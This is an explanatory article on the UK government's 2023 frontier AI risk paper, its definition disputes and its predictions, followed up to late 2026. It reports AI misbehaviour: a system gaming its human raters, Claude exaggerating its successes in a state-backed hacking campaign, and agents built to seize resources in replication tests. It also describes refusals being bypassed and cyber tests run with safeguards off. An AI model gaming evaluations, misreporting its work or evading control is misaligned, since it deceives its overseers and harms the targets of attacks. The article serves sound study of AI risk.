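# "Capabilities and risks from frontier AI": the UK government's discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit

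## What is the paper, who produced it, and what did it mean by "frontier AI"?

"Capabilities and risks from frontier AI" is a discussion paper that the UK government published on 25 October 2023, a week before it hosted an international summit on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). It discusses what the most advanced AI models could do at the time, how they might improve and what harm they might cause. The government called these models "frontier AI". In 2023 most of them were large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word and are used to run chatbots such as ChatGPT. Two annexes came out with the paper, and a third followed in April 2025.

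The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had set out the plan in late September in an introductory guide, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). DSIT expected around 100 participants from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and set five objectives. The first was "a shared understanding of the risks posed by frontier AI", which the discussion paper was meant to inform. The others were a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research, and a showcase of the good that safe AI could do. On the summit's second day, the government turned its AI research team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, into a permanent AI Safety Institute, according to its press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

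### The documents and their status

Another press release, the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, presented the original documents as one report in three parts. The main part is the discussion paper, which appears on the government's website as *Frontier AI*. Annex A, *Future risks of frontier AI*, is by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence. Annex B, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, is a short threat assessment based partly on intelligence assessments.

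In Annex A, GO-Science promised a fuller set of scenarios for 2030 "shortly". These became Annex C, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024), which is dated January 2024 but was not put online with the other documents until 28 April 2025, some eighteen months after the summit it was meant to inform. Sources also differ on the date of the original release. The landing page, the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), gives 25 October, while the press release gives "today (Thursday 26 October)", the day the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, gave a speech about AI.

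No part of the paper is government policy. The government put a disclaimer to that effect on the landing page and another in the paper's acknowledgements, and GO-Science printed its own at the head of Annex A. In the press release, however, Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, called the UK "the first country in the world to formally summarise the risks" of the technology. Her claim is consistent with the disclaimers, since a government can summarise a debate without taking a side in it, but the paper cannot accurately be quoted as the British position on AI risk.

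### Drafters, reviewers and advisers

The discussion paper names no drafters. Its acknowledgements thank a panel of eight reviewers who "only provided comments for consideration", and the government stressed that the text does not represent their views. Two of the reviewers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, also sat on the advisory board of the government's own Frontier AI Taskforce, whose first progress report describes both (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of the research institute Mila, had shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. Christiano had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, before co-founding the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The landing page calls the whole panel "external", but that describes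 Bengio and Christiano only loosely, given their advisory roles.

John McDermid directed a programme on the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York. Arvind Narayanan was a computer scientist at Princeton, and Alexander Babuta worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The other three worked at companies: Sara Hooker at Cohere, William Isaac at Google DeepMind, and Irene Solaiman at Hugging Face, which hosts openly released models.

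Members of the panel had publicly disagreed about AI risk. In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Narayanan, writing with Sayash Kapoor, replied that the letter was misleading and focused on speculative dangers at the expense of present ones. The discussion paper often says that some experts fear a risk and others doubt it. This may be partly because the panel was divided, but outsiders can't tell, since the text does not show which comments DSIT took up.

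GO-Science was more open about its advisers. It consulted over 50 experts for Annex A between April and September 2023 and named 50 people. Seven of them worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and its chief AGI scientist, Shane Legg. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, had one each. The list also includes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture, as well as people much less keen on the frontier agenda, such as Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who studies science and society. Stilgoe complained publicly the week before the paper appeared that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda", as Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the history of the term, records.

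GO-Science had consulted many people with a stake in the answer, so it added a caution about their views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level or above on most cognitive tasks. It wrote that many of the experts who expected frontier AI to lead to AGI soon had a commercial interest in saying so, while independent researchers generally could not inspect how the models worked. The companies also had to attract investors and users. GO-Science judged it "highly likely" that such incentives influenced what industry figures said in public and in private, which presumably includes what they told GO-Science.

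But GO-Science also thought people inside the laboratories might know more than anyone else about the next generation of models, so the people best placed to make predictions also had the most at stake in them. That stake is a good reason to want other evidence, but it doesn't make the predictions false, and GO-Science proposed no way to adjust for it. It reported the range of opinion and left readers to decide how much weight to give each view.

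### The definition

DSIT took its definition of frontier AI from the September guide, and all three annexes repeat it with small changes. Frontier AI means "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many kinds of work and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

"General-purpose" separates frontier models from narrow AI, which does one task or a small set of tasks well, such as playing chess. "Highly capable" adds very little, because any model that matches the best ones is already highly capable, and the shorter definition in the discussion paper's glossary loses nothing by omitting the phrase. The rest of the definition depends on the comparison with "today's most advanced models", and DSIT left most of that comparison open. It named no benchmark, amount of computing power or cost above which a model qualifies. It also did not say whether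 a model must match the leaders at everything or only at some things, which matters when one system is better at code and another at images.

The paper's examples suggest that it applied its definition loosely. It gives the models underlying ChatGPT, Claude and Google's chatbot Bard as the main examples of frontier AI. At the time, ChatGPT used GPT-4 only for paying users and the older GPT-3.5 for everyone else. The paper itself reports that GPT-3.5 scored below most humans on calculus questions, while GPT-4 scored around the human median. If the definition's requirement that a model "match" the most advanced models is taken literally, GPT-3.5 was not frontier AI in October 2023.

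The definition does not mention danger, although an earlier one from 2023 had centred on it. On 6 July, Markus Anderljung and a large group of co-authors, some of them from OpenAI, published the paper "Frontier AI Regulation". It defined frontier AI, as quoted by Making Science Public, as very capable foundation models whose abilities might be dangerous enough "to pose severe risks to public safety". (A foundation model is trained on very broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.) Four days later, in a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, Anderljung and two colleagues gave examples of such abilities, such as designing chemical weapons, exploiting flaws in safety-critical software, producing persuasive disinformation at scale and evading human control.

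The British government first adopted this version of the definition. On 7 September it renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its announcement repeated the post's definition nearly word for word. UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023) also reported the opening of that definition. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament that month likewise tied the new name to systems that could pose significant risks. By the end of September, the definition in the guide to the summit no longer mentioned danger.

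The replacement came mostly from industry. On 26 July OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had founded the Frontier Model Forum. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes the Forum's definition, which covers large models that can do many different things and that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". DSIT acknowledged in the guide that it was building on definitions from civil society and companies. Its main addition to the Forum's definition was the words "match or". Read literally, the Forum's wording covers only models that nobody has released yet, because no existing model can exceed the most advanced existing model. DSIT's wording also covers the best models already on sale.

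DSIT gave no reason in the guide for dropping the test of danger. One effect was that nobody had to show a model was dangerous before putting it on the summit's agenda.

### Where the documents disagree

The discussion paper reprints a diagram showing which of four kinds of system fall within the summit's scope. Frontier AI is in scope, as is narrow AI "with dangerous capabilities", such as models for bioengineering. Low-risk narrow systems and "sub-frontier foundation models" are out of scope. These criteria are odd because narrow systems qualify by being dangerous but general ones by being among the best, so a general model that trails the leaders is excluded even if it could help somebody build a weapon.

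In the guide, DSIT explained that it included some narrow systems because it could not know how narrow or general the riskiest AI of the future would be, and because general systems might use narrow ones as tools. But the text right below the diagram in the discussion paper excludes "powerful narrow AI", such as the Go-playing AlphaGo, the image generator DALL·E 3, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The two are consistent if the diagram shows the scope of the summit and the text describes the scope of the paper. Even so, the paper does cover some narrow systems. Its pages on biological weapons discuss AlphaFold2 and the protein-design tool RFDiffusion, because a frontier model could make such tools easier to use. Its timeline of recent achievements includes a narrow system's discovery of new matrix-multiplication algorithms. Annex B is about generative AI, meaning any AI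 that creates new content, which includes image generators like DALL·E 3.

In September DSIT limited the summit to misuse and loss of control, and left bias, misinformation and job losses to national governments and other international bodies. A month later, the discussion paper added a heading for societal harms.

The strangest mistake is in Annex A. GO-Science states the definition twice in its opening pages, then about twenty paragraphs later lists what future systems will need to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI": better memory, planning, accuracy and autonomy, a better grasp of the physical world, and some ability to improve themselves after release. These can't be requirements, because the most advanced model of the day matches itself, so at least one model always fully meets the government's definition, even without these improvements. GO-Science later writes that most definitions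 of AGI would require the same capabilities. The earlier sentence would make sense if it said "AGI" instead of "Frontier AI", and an earlier draft may have said that.

### GPT-4, then and now

GPT-4 is a good example of how much these choices matter. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and it was still the leading model when the discussion paper came out. The table shows whether GPT-4 counts as frontier AI under each wording, in October 2023 and in December 2026.

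| Wording | October 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and others: could have severely dangerous capabilities | Arguable | Arguable |
| Frontier Model Forum: exceeds the best existing models | No | No |
| UK government, with "today" fixed at October 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| UK government, with "today" moving along | Yes | No |

The last "No" is clear. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the successor to Annex C, cites measurements by METR, which tests how long a task AI models can complete by themselves. In March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release, the best models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person around 4 minutes. By February 2026 the figure was 12 hours, 180 times as long. GO-Science now calls models slightly less capable than the leaders "sub-frontier", and GPT-4 probably wouldn't qualify even for that group.

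If "today" always refers to 2023, GPT-4 remains a frontier model permanently, as does every general model that has since overtaken it, including many small, cheap ones. The category then keeps growing until "frontier" no longer distinguishes some general models from others. If "today" instead means the date of reading, the category stays small, but models drop out of it without having changed.

The government never said explicitly whether its definition was fixed or would move as AI advanced, but the evidence favours a moving one. In Annex A, GO-Science lists the kinds of model that qualified "as of October 2023", and for its scenarios it treats frontier AI as the most capable and general models available in 2030. In a terminology box in Annex C, GO-Science writes that a model like GPT-4 arguably meets the definition but that what counts as frontier "will change over time".

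### The quarrel over the term

In July 2023, Andrew Strait was associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI. Infosecurity Magazine quotes him that month calling "frontier model" "an undefinable moving-target term" that keeps existing models away from governance and regulation. Other critics suspected that this was deliberate, because if the risky models are always the next ones, companies can welcome regulation and keep selling the models they have.

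Strait was writing two months before the British definition existed. The objection is correct about the Forum's "exceed", because that wording leaves out every model on the market. DSIT's "match or" brings in the leading models of the moment, but not a model that has been out for two or three years and has millions of users, even though that model still has all its flaws. If the developer released it openly, for anyone to copy and change, the release can't be undone either. The discussion paper makes that point about open release but doesn't connect it to the definition.

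Other critics objected to the word "frontier" itself more than to how it was defined. Schneier on Security's *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) connects it with American land grabs and gold rushes, in which the idea of open territory gave people permission to exploit it. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called for rejecting the term altogether. Stilgoe and Infosecurity Magazine overreached in claiming that OpenAI had coined it, which would make a government's adoption of it look bad. Making Science Public found a Chinese minister quoted on "frontier AI-related science issues" in *China Daily* in March 2018, and other uses from that year and the next in which the phrase just means research at the leading edge. The July 2023 paper gave the term its first careful definition, and most of its authors did not work at OpenAI. The "match or exceed" wording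 is the part that came from industry.

There is still a decent case for a relative definition. Any fixed threshold would soon be out of date, and DSIT noted that future frontier systems might not be language models. A definition based on danger has a worse problem, because somebody has to know about the danger first. The discussion paper explains that developers could not reliably predict which abilities a larger model would gain, and that users often discovered new ones only after release. Rank is easier to observe, since a government can identify the leading models, about which the least is known, before it knows what they can do.

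The definition works well enough for deciding which models to test first, which was the government's pressing question in 2023. When the chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce arrived in June, DSIT employed only one researcher with experience of frontier AI. With so few people to do the testing, it made sense to start with the newest and strongest models. The definition is much less useful for deciding when a developer's obligations should end, because a model that could help with a cyberattack in 2023 can still do so after a better one comes out. In October 2023 no legal obligation depended on the word "frontier", so the government did not yet need to settle this question.

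## What risks does the paper describe, and how does it argue for them?

DSIT groups the risks of frontier AI into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Before discussing these, it lists "cross cutting risk factors", technical and social conditions that make several kinds of harm more likely or more severe. This list is the best-supported part of the paper, and the later arguments rely on it heavily.

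### The risk factors

Frontier models work in open-ended settings such as free conversation, where nobody can test every input. They often fail when a situation differs enough from their training data, and ordinary users then get wrong answers. Safeguards fail in the same way, which makes misuse easier. In 2023, users could often get past a chatbot's refusal of a harmful request simply by prompting it to respond affirmatively. Thousands of papers on the problem had not solved it.

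The paper's argument about loss of control starts from what it calls the specification problem. Developers can't write a complex goal out in code, so they train a model to score well on some measure of human preferences, and it may learn to satisfy the measure without doing what they wanted. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers tried to train a system to grasp a ball with a robotic claw. It learned instead to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which made the people rating it think it had succeeded.

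Good testing might catch such faults, but DSIT described the testing of frontier AI as "ad-hoc", without established standards like those in aviation or nuclear engineering. Researchers who looked inside models had explained only a small fraction of the behaviour of toy versions, and testing a model on some inputs revealed little about how it would respond to others. Users could also improve a model cheaply after its release, with better prompts or with software that lets it browse the web, so a model might pass its tests and then become more capable. Weak testing makes it harder to estimate how large or small every other risk is.

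Some uses are also hard to track. A developer that offers a model through an online interface can monitor it and withdraw it. The developer of an open model can do neither, and anyone can remove the model's safety features fairly cheaply. DSIT nevertheless called open release essential for innovation and research. Keeping a model behind an interface does not always stop others from using its answers to train a model that lacks its safety features, as researchers did when they trained Alpaca, an open model, on answers from GPT-3.5.

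The remaining factors are economic. An AI company bears only part of the cost when its product does harm, so it has too little reason to invest in safety, much as a polluter has too little reason to cut carbon emissions. Competition makes this worse because a company that slows down to test its models falls behind its rivals. DSIT also worried about too little competition. High training costs keep small firms out, and a few dominant companies could leave users with less choice and less control over their data. Both worries are reasonable, but DSIT did not discuss how a remedy for one may aggravate the other, since more rivals would dilute market power and might also push companies to develop AI faster.

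### Societal harms

These harms can occur without a malicious user. Frontier AI makes convincing fakes cheap to produce, and it also generates false statements by accident, which users then pass on. DSIT expected the effects to appear first in news, courts and public safety. Once convincing fakes exist, people can also disown genuine recordings. One footnote points to a case in which Tesla's lawyers argued that statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes. DSIT called the risk to the information environment "significant". Its main statistic comes from Ofcom, the communications regulator, which had found that 30% of British adults online were unsure whether information was true or did not think about it. That suggests many people are easy to mislead, but it does not measure how much AI adds to the problem.

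DSIT was calmer about jobs. It listed IT, finance and law as the sectors most exposed to disruption but did not estimate how many jobs would disappear. It pointed out that 60% of today's job categories did not exist in 1940, and said new roles might roughly offset lost ones, as they did before 1980.

The evidence on bias is firmer, because researchers had already found bias in working systems. Models learn stereotypes from the text they train on. Deleting race and gender from the data rarely helps, since a model can infer them from names and locations. DSIT was most concerned about hiring, lending and healthcare. It also called bias "a kind of alignment problem", because a biased model behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

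### Misuse

Following Annex B, DSIT thought it almost certain that frontier AI would keep making attacks easier for people with little skill, but it was unsure how much easier.

DSIT's worry about biological and chemical weapons is that a model can explain the science, help with laboratory problems and make specialised design tools easier to use. DSIT acknowledged that experts disagreed about the size of the risk, that current models had a limited effect, and that laboratory work remained a significant barrier. Most importantly, it admitted that studies had not yet controlled for what people could find with a web search. Without that comparison, a study can show that a model gives out dangerous information, but not whether it makes anybody more dangerous. Researchers at the RAND Corporation were working on such a comparison, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from CSIS,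 a Washington think tank. Six of the sixteen footnotes in DSIT's passage cite the same Nuclear Threat Initiative report, which readers couldn't check because it hadn't been published yet.

The case on cyberattacks is stronger because criminals were already using AI, for example to imitate the voices of trusted contacts and to write phishing messages, which trick people into giving up their passwords. But DSIT said that attackers got limited help from models, since the models often made things up. It expected later systems to make attacks faster and perhaps carry them out alone. It left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the end, though it thought defence might lag at first.

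DSIT slightly weakened its own case on disinformation by noting that human propagandists were already cheap. There was decent evidence that AI text could pass as human, since people in a test of GPT-3 told AI and human text apart only about 52% of the time. DSIT worried more about messages tailored to a single reader by systems that learn from millions of conversations. Its only footnote for the claim that such messages persuade better cites a news story about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

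### How people might lose control

DSIT described two ways in which people could lose control of AI, and they call for quite different evidence.

In the gradual version, people choose to hand over decisions to AI. DSIT argued that organisations already use systems that produce harmful results, such as recommendation algorithms that promote extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients, because these systems are cheap or do at least as well as people. As AI improves, the incentive to rely on it grows, and many people trust it too much. In a Deloitte survey, 43% of users of generative AI believed that its answers were always factually correct. Once the economy depends on AI, taking back control becomes difficult and risky. AI systems might then steer society against its long-term interests without anyone having planned it, and people might see this happening and still fail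 to stop it.

The steps about incentives and excessive trust rest on evidence. The examples of misbehaviour are less convincing. DSIT called all these systems "misaligned", but an algorithm that gets diagnoses wrong may simply be inaccurate rather than pursuing an unintended goal. The claim that dependence would become irreversible is conjecture, which DSIT supported with an analogy to climate change and two essays that imagine how such a failure might look.

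In the more dramatic version, AI systems act to reduce human control. A system would need a disposition to do this and enough capability to succeed against countermeasures. A bad actor could supply the disposition, for instance by instructing a system to preserve itself at all costs. The disposition could also come from unintended goals, because developers cannot guarantee that a system has the goals they intended. Many possible goals are easier to achieve with less human interference, since people might switch the system off, and future systems may pursue their goals consistently. A system with the wrong goals might therefore work against human control without anyone telling it to.

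Only the point about unintended goals had experimental support in 2023, from many laboratory examples including the robotic claw. DSIT cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the claim that escaping control would help a system achieve such goals, but gave no observed case. The reasoning is plausible, but it relied on a guess about how consistently future systems would pursue goals.

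DSIT pointed to early signs of capabilities for manipulation, cyberattack and autonomous replication, but judged them too weak to pose significant risks yet. Even a capable system with the wrong disposition would cause a catastrophe only if it had or gained control over important systems, such as military or financial ones. DSIT called this "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of the company Aligned AI, which works on this problem, read the paper as making a "bold claim" that frontier AI may destroy humanity. The paper is more tentative than that, with a "may" or a "might" at nearly every step of its argument.

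### Two experiments on capability

DSIT could cite experiments for the capability step of its argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned participants to three groups of about 500. One group wrote alone. The other two had a writing assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media was good for society in one group and bad in the other.

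In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. On the full scale of answers, the favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant moved it by 0.19 in the other direction. These effects are small by the usual conventions, but few people noticed the influence. Only 10% of those who probably shared the assistant's view already found its suggestions unbalanced.

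DSIT overstated the result a little. It wrote that 1,500 participants had used the opinionated model, but a third of them had no assistant. It also wrote that participants had "changed their opinion", but Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions beforehand, to avoid committing people to a view. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the assistant very probably did cause the difference between the groups. Whether the effect lasted is unknown, because participants took the survey in the same short session. The researchers also chose a topic on which they expected few entrenched views.

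In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) studied how close AI agents were to replicating, which included earning money, using it to buy computing power, installing copies of themselves and changing strategy when a plan failed. Paul Christiano, who reviewed the discussion paper, was a co-author. The team built four agents by connecting versions of GPT-4 and Claude to software that let the models run commands, and gave each agent 12 tasks that it considered easier than replicating in the wild.

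Nine of the 48 runs succeeded completely, all on four simple tasks such as finding a password in a file system or looking up an election figure on Wikipedia. No agent set up a usable Bitcoin wallet. In a phishing exercise against a student who had agreed to take part, one agent researched a different person with the same name and built an unconvincing login page. Another agent, told to make sure its own software always restarted, issued a command that would have shut that software down if it had been running on that machine.

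Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were "far from capable" of replicating by themselves. They also warned that their tests could not rule out that the next generation would be able to, since better software, further training or larger models might improve agents quickly. DSIT's summary, that agents "can perform some relevant tasks", is accurate but makes them sound more capable than the study found. In another footnote, DSIT used the same study to show how badly agents handled long tasks.

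Neither experiment is evidence about whether models are inclined to reduce human control. The writing assistant argued for the side that the researchers had chosen. In the replication tests, the researchers overrode the models' refusals, ten times in the phishing run alone, and the simplest agent's standing instructions were to "gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible". DSIT cited no case of a frontier model trying to reduce human control without being told to.

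### What Annex A added

GO-Science used eight categories of future risk in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. Most of them fit under DSIT's headings.

| Category in Annex A | Place in the discussion paper |
|---|---|
| New capabilities for malicious actors | Misuse |
| Misapplication by people who mean no harm | Mostly societal harms |
| Poor performance at the intended job, such as biased decisions | Societal harms |
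| Unintended results when AI systems interact | No heading |
| Effects on society, politics and the economy | Societal harms |
| Harm by an autonomous model outside human control | Loss of control |
| Reliance on AI that people cannot undo | Loss of control |
| Public concern that costs society the benefits of AI | No heading |

In its introduction, DSIT called a loss of trust in AI "the overarching risk". That is an odd choice for a paper that goes on to discuss biological weapons, and DSIT did not develop the idea.

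GO-Science went further on existential risk, by which it meant human extinction or the collapse of society, and described three pathways to it. A self-improving system could pursue its goals in a way that harms people, and avoid correction. People could also come to depend irreversibly on systems they don't fully understand. These two pathways resemble DSIT's arguments. The third is a single point of failure, in which one company wins the AI race, its model ends up controlling many key systems, and those systems fail. In the discussion paper, market concentration only aggravates other risks, but in this pathway it could lead to the catastrophe itself, even if no AI system had goals of its own.

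GO-Science then found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI. This finding is not evidence that such a threat exists, and GO-Science added that many experts thought it very unlikely and saw few plausible routes to it. Someone can think an event very unlikely and still have no test that excludes it. GO-Science listed five capabilities that would raise the risk, including evading shutdown and recognising when a test is under way, and wrote that there was no agreed way to measure them. The finding therefore largely reflects the poor state of testing in 2023. That would hardly matter for a minor risk, but with extinction at stake, a government has good reason to want the measurements.

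In its summary, GO-Science wrote that many experts consider the threat "highly unlikely", which caused avoidable confusion. The probability yardstick at the end of Annex A, a scale that British intelligence analysts use, defines that phrase as a 10 to 20% chance, which would be alarming for human extinction. GO-Science presumably meant the phrase in its everyday sense.

### Present harms and future ones

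Some critics thought the attention to hypothetical disasters was itself a problem. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that AI already contributes to wrongful arrests, wage theft and discrimination in healthcare. They said companies' talk of extinction distracts regulators from these harms. They also attacked the science behind such talk, citing a Microsoft study of GPT-4, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", as an example of junk science. DSIT's paper cites that study several times, and also cites Bender and Hanna. Their view that language models cannot reason has aged badly, but their argument about priorities doesn't depend on it. Bender was still making that argument in May 2026, according to Tech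 Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

Davies and Birtwistle (2023) of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned in *Seizing the 'AI moment'* that defining AI safety mainly by extreme risks would leave every existing system outside international governance. They argued that risk depends on where people use a system as well as on what it can do, so systems far behind the frontier can also cause harm. Five days after the government's discussion paper came out, more than 100 civil society organisations wrote to Rishi Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023) reports in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* that they called the summit "overly focused on speculation", wrote about people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm's decision, and objected that the workers and communities most affected had little say.

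The government could reply that its paper covers present harms. The pages on societal harms are about as long as those on loss of control, and they discuss hiring and lending, two of the critics' examples. In Annex A, GO-Science wrote that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient", and that work on current harms is good preparation for future ones. The signatories of the letter made nearly the same point. Gizmodo gave a lopsided picture of the paper by picking out bioweapons, cyberattacks and "a manipulative evil AI love interest".

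This reply refutes the charge that the government ignored present harms, but much of the criticism still holds. The discussion paper does not cover predictive policing, the working conditions of people who label training data, or the artists and authors whose work companies used without payment. Many of the systems critics had in mind are narrow, and the paper's scope excludes narrow systems. GO-Science also valued work on present harms partly as practice for later, whereas the critics wanted help for people who were already losing jobs and loans.

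The critics did not show that work on future risks had taken money or staff from work on present ones. Davies and Birtwistle accepted that the two need not compete, since testing before release helps with both. But people working on the two did compete for the limited seats at the two-day summit. CSIS reports that most of the civil society groups that came to London were not invited and met at the British Library instead.

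## What did the paper and its annexes expect, and what has happened since?

DSIT made few firm predictions in the discussion paper. It mostly described what AI could do in October 2023 and said that later systems might do more. Annex B makes firmer predictions and gives probabilities and a rough deadline for some of them. Annex C contains five scenarios for 2030, which GO-Science did not intend as predictions.

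### Odds and deadlines

In Annex B the UK government used the probability yardstick that also appears in Annex A. It covers seven phrases.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

Forecasts like these are hard to prove wrong. About three in ten of the events that analysts call "unlikely" should happen, so one such event happening doesn't show that the forecast was mistaken. Checking the analysts would require collecting many forecasts that use the same phrase and counting how often the events occurred, but Annex B has only three that use "unlikely" or "highly unlikely". A single outcome does provide some evidence, though it is weak. If an event happens, it favours a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance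 over one who gave it 30%, by three to one.

A wrong forecast is more embarrassing if it was called "almost certain", but the government mostly used that phrase for safe claims, such as that companies would release larger and better models. Some of its more striking claims have no probability attached. For example, it wrote that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026, a claim that no outcome could prove wrong.

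The deadline is also unclear. The government wrote "to 2025" and "by 2025" in most places but "over the next 18 months" in another, which would end in April 2025. "By 2025" could mean by the start of the year or by its end. The end of 2025 is the best date to use for claims that something would not happen, because anything that had not happened by then had not happened earlier.

### Automated hacking

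The government judged it unlikely that generative AI would "fully automate computer hacking by 2025". It was right, but attackers had automated a lot of their work by then. In November 2025 Anthropic reported, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made a handful of important decisions in each attack. Claude also exaggerated its successes, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders could not check its estimate.

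In August 2025 Anthropic also described a criminal who sold ransomware written with Claude's help and apparently could not have written it alone. This case fits the government's near-certainty that AI would help unskilled attackers, but fits less well with another judgement in Annex B, that criminals would have less success using AI to create new malware.

Progress sped up after the deadline. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long a hacking task a model can complete by itself, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

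AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks for models to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, a small and weakly defended network. A later version completed both ranges AISI was then using.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder test. AISI had planted weaknesses for models to find in the earlier range, but it planted none in Zero Energy and had the network's design reviewed for security, according to the abstract of its technical paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's two Astra models broke in without human help in every run they completed, but its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest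 cyber test in five hours*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Results on real software and hardware were more mixed. The security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

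Annex B does not define "fully automate", so it is hard to say whether this counts. The "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework is close to a definition. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI said before releasing GPT-6 Astra that it could not rule out that the model met this threshold, and AISI considers its results consistent with a "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The failures on Irregular's "Elite" challenges suggest that some hacking still needs people. Even so, eleven months after the end of 2025, AI could do most of what the government had thought unlikely by that year, at least in tests.

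### Open models

The government thought it highly unlikely that open models would be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025. In Annex A, GO-Science reported that most of its experts agreed, because open developers lacked the money and computing power. It named Meta as a possible exception.

This prediction held too. In AISI's 2025 tests, open models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on hacking tasks. In 2026 the gap had narrowed to about four months, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI warned that the narrower gap might not last, because it could not tell from its measurement whether open models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. These figures cover only hacking, but the strongest models overall are still closed as of December 2026, and the best open ones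 come from Chinese companies rather than from Meta.

The length of the lead matters more for safety than being ahead. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model four months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader can. It may also have weaker safeguards. The open model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused to take software apart to study it, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before attackers have anything similar. Annex B covers who would be ahead, but a government planning its defences also needed an estimate of how far ahead they would be.

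### Agents and replication

In the discussion paper, DSIT wrote that AI agents struggled with most tasks. It said they "often get stuck in loops", cannot correct themselves and fail at crucial steps, which was a fair description in 2023. DSIT did not predict how long these problems would last, but it listed possible remedies, including long-term memory, better software around the model and more training data from long tasks. It also recorded the view that some limitations might be permanent.

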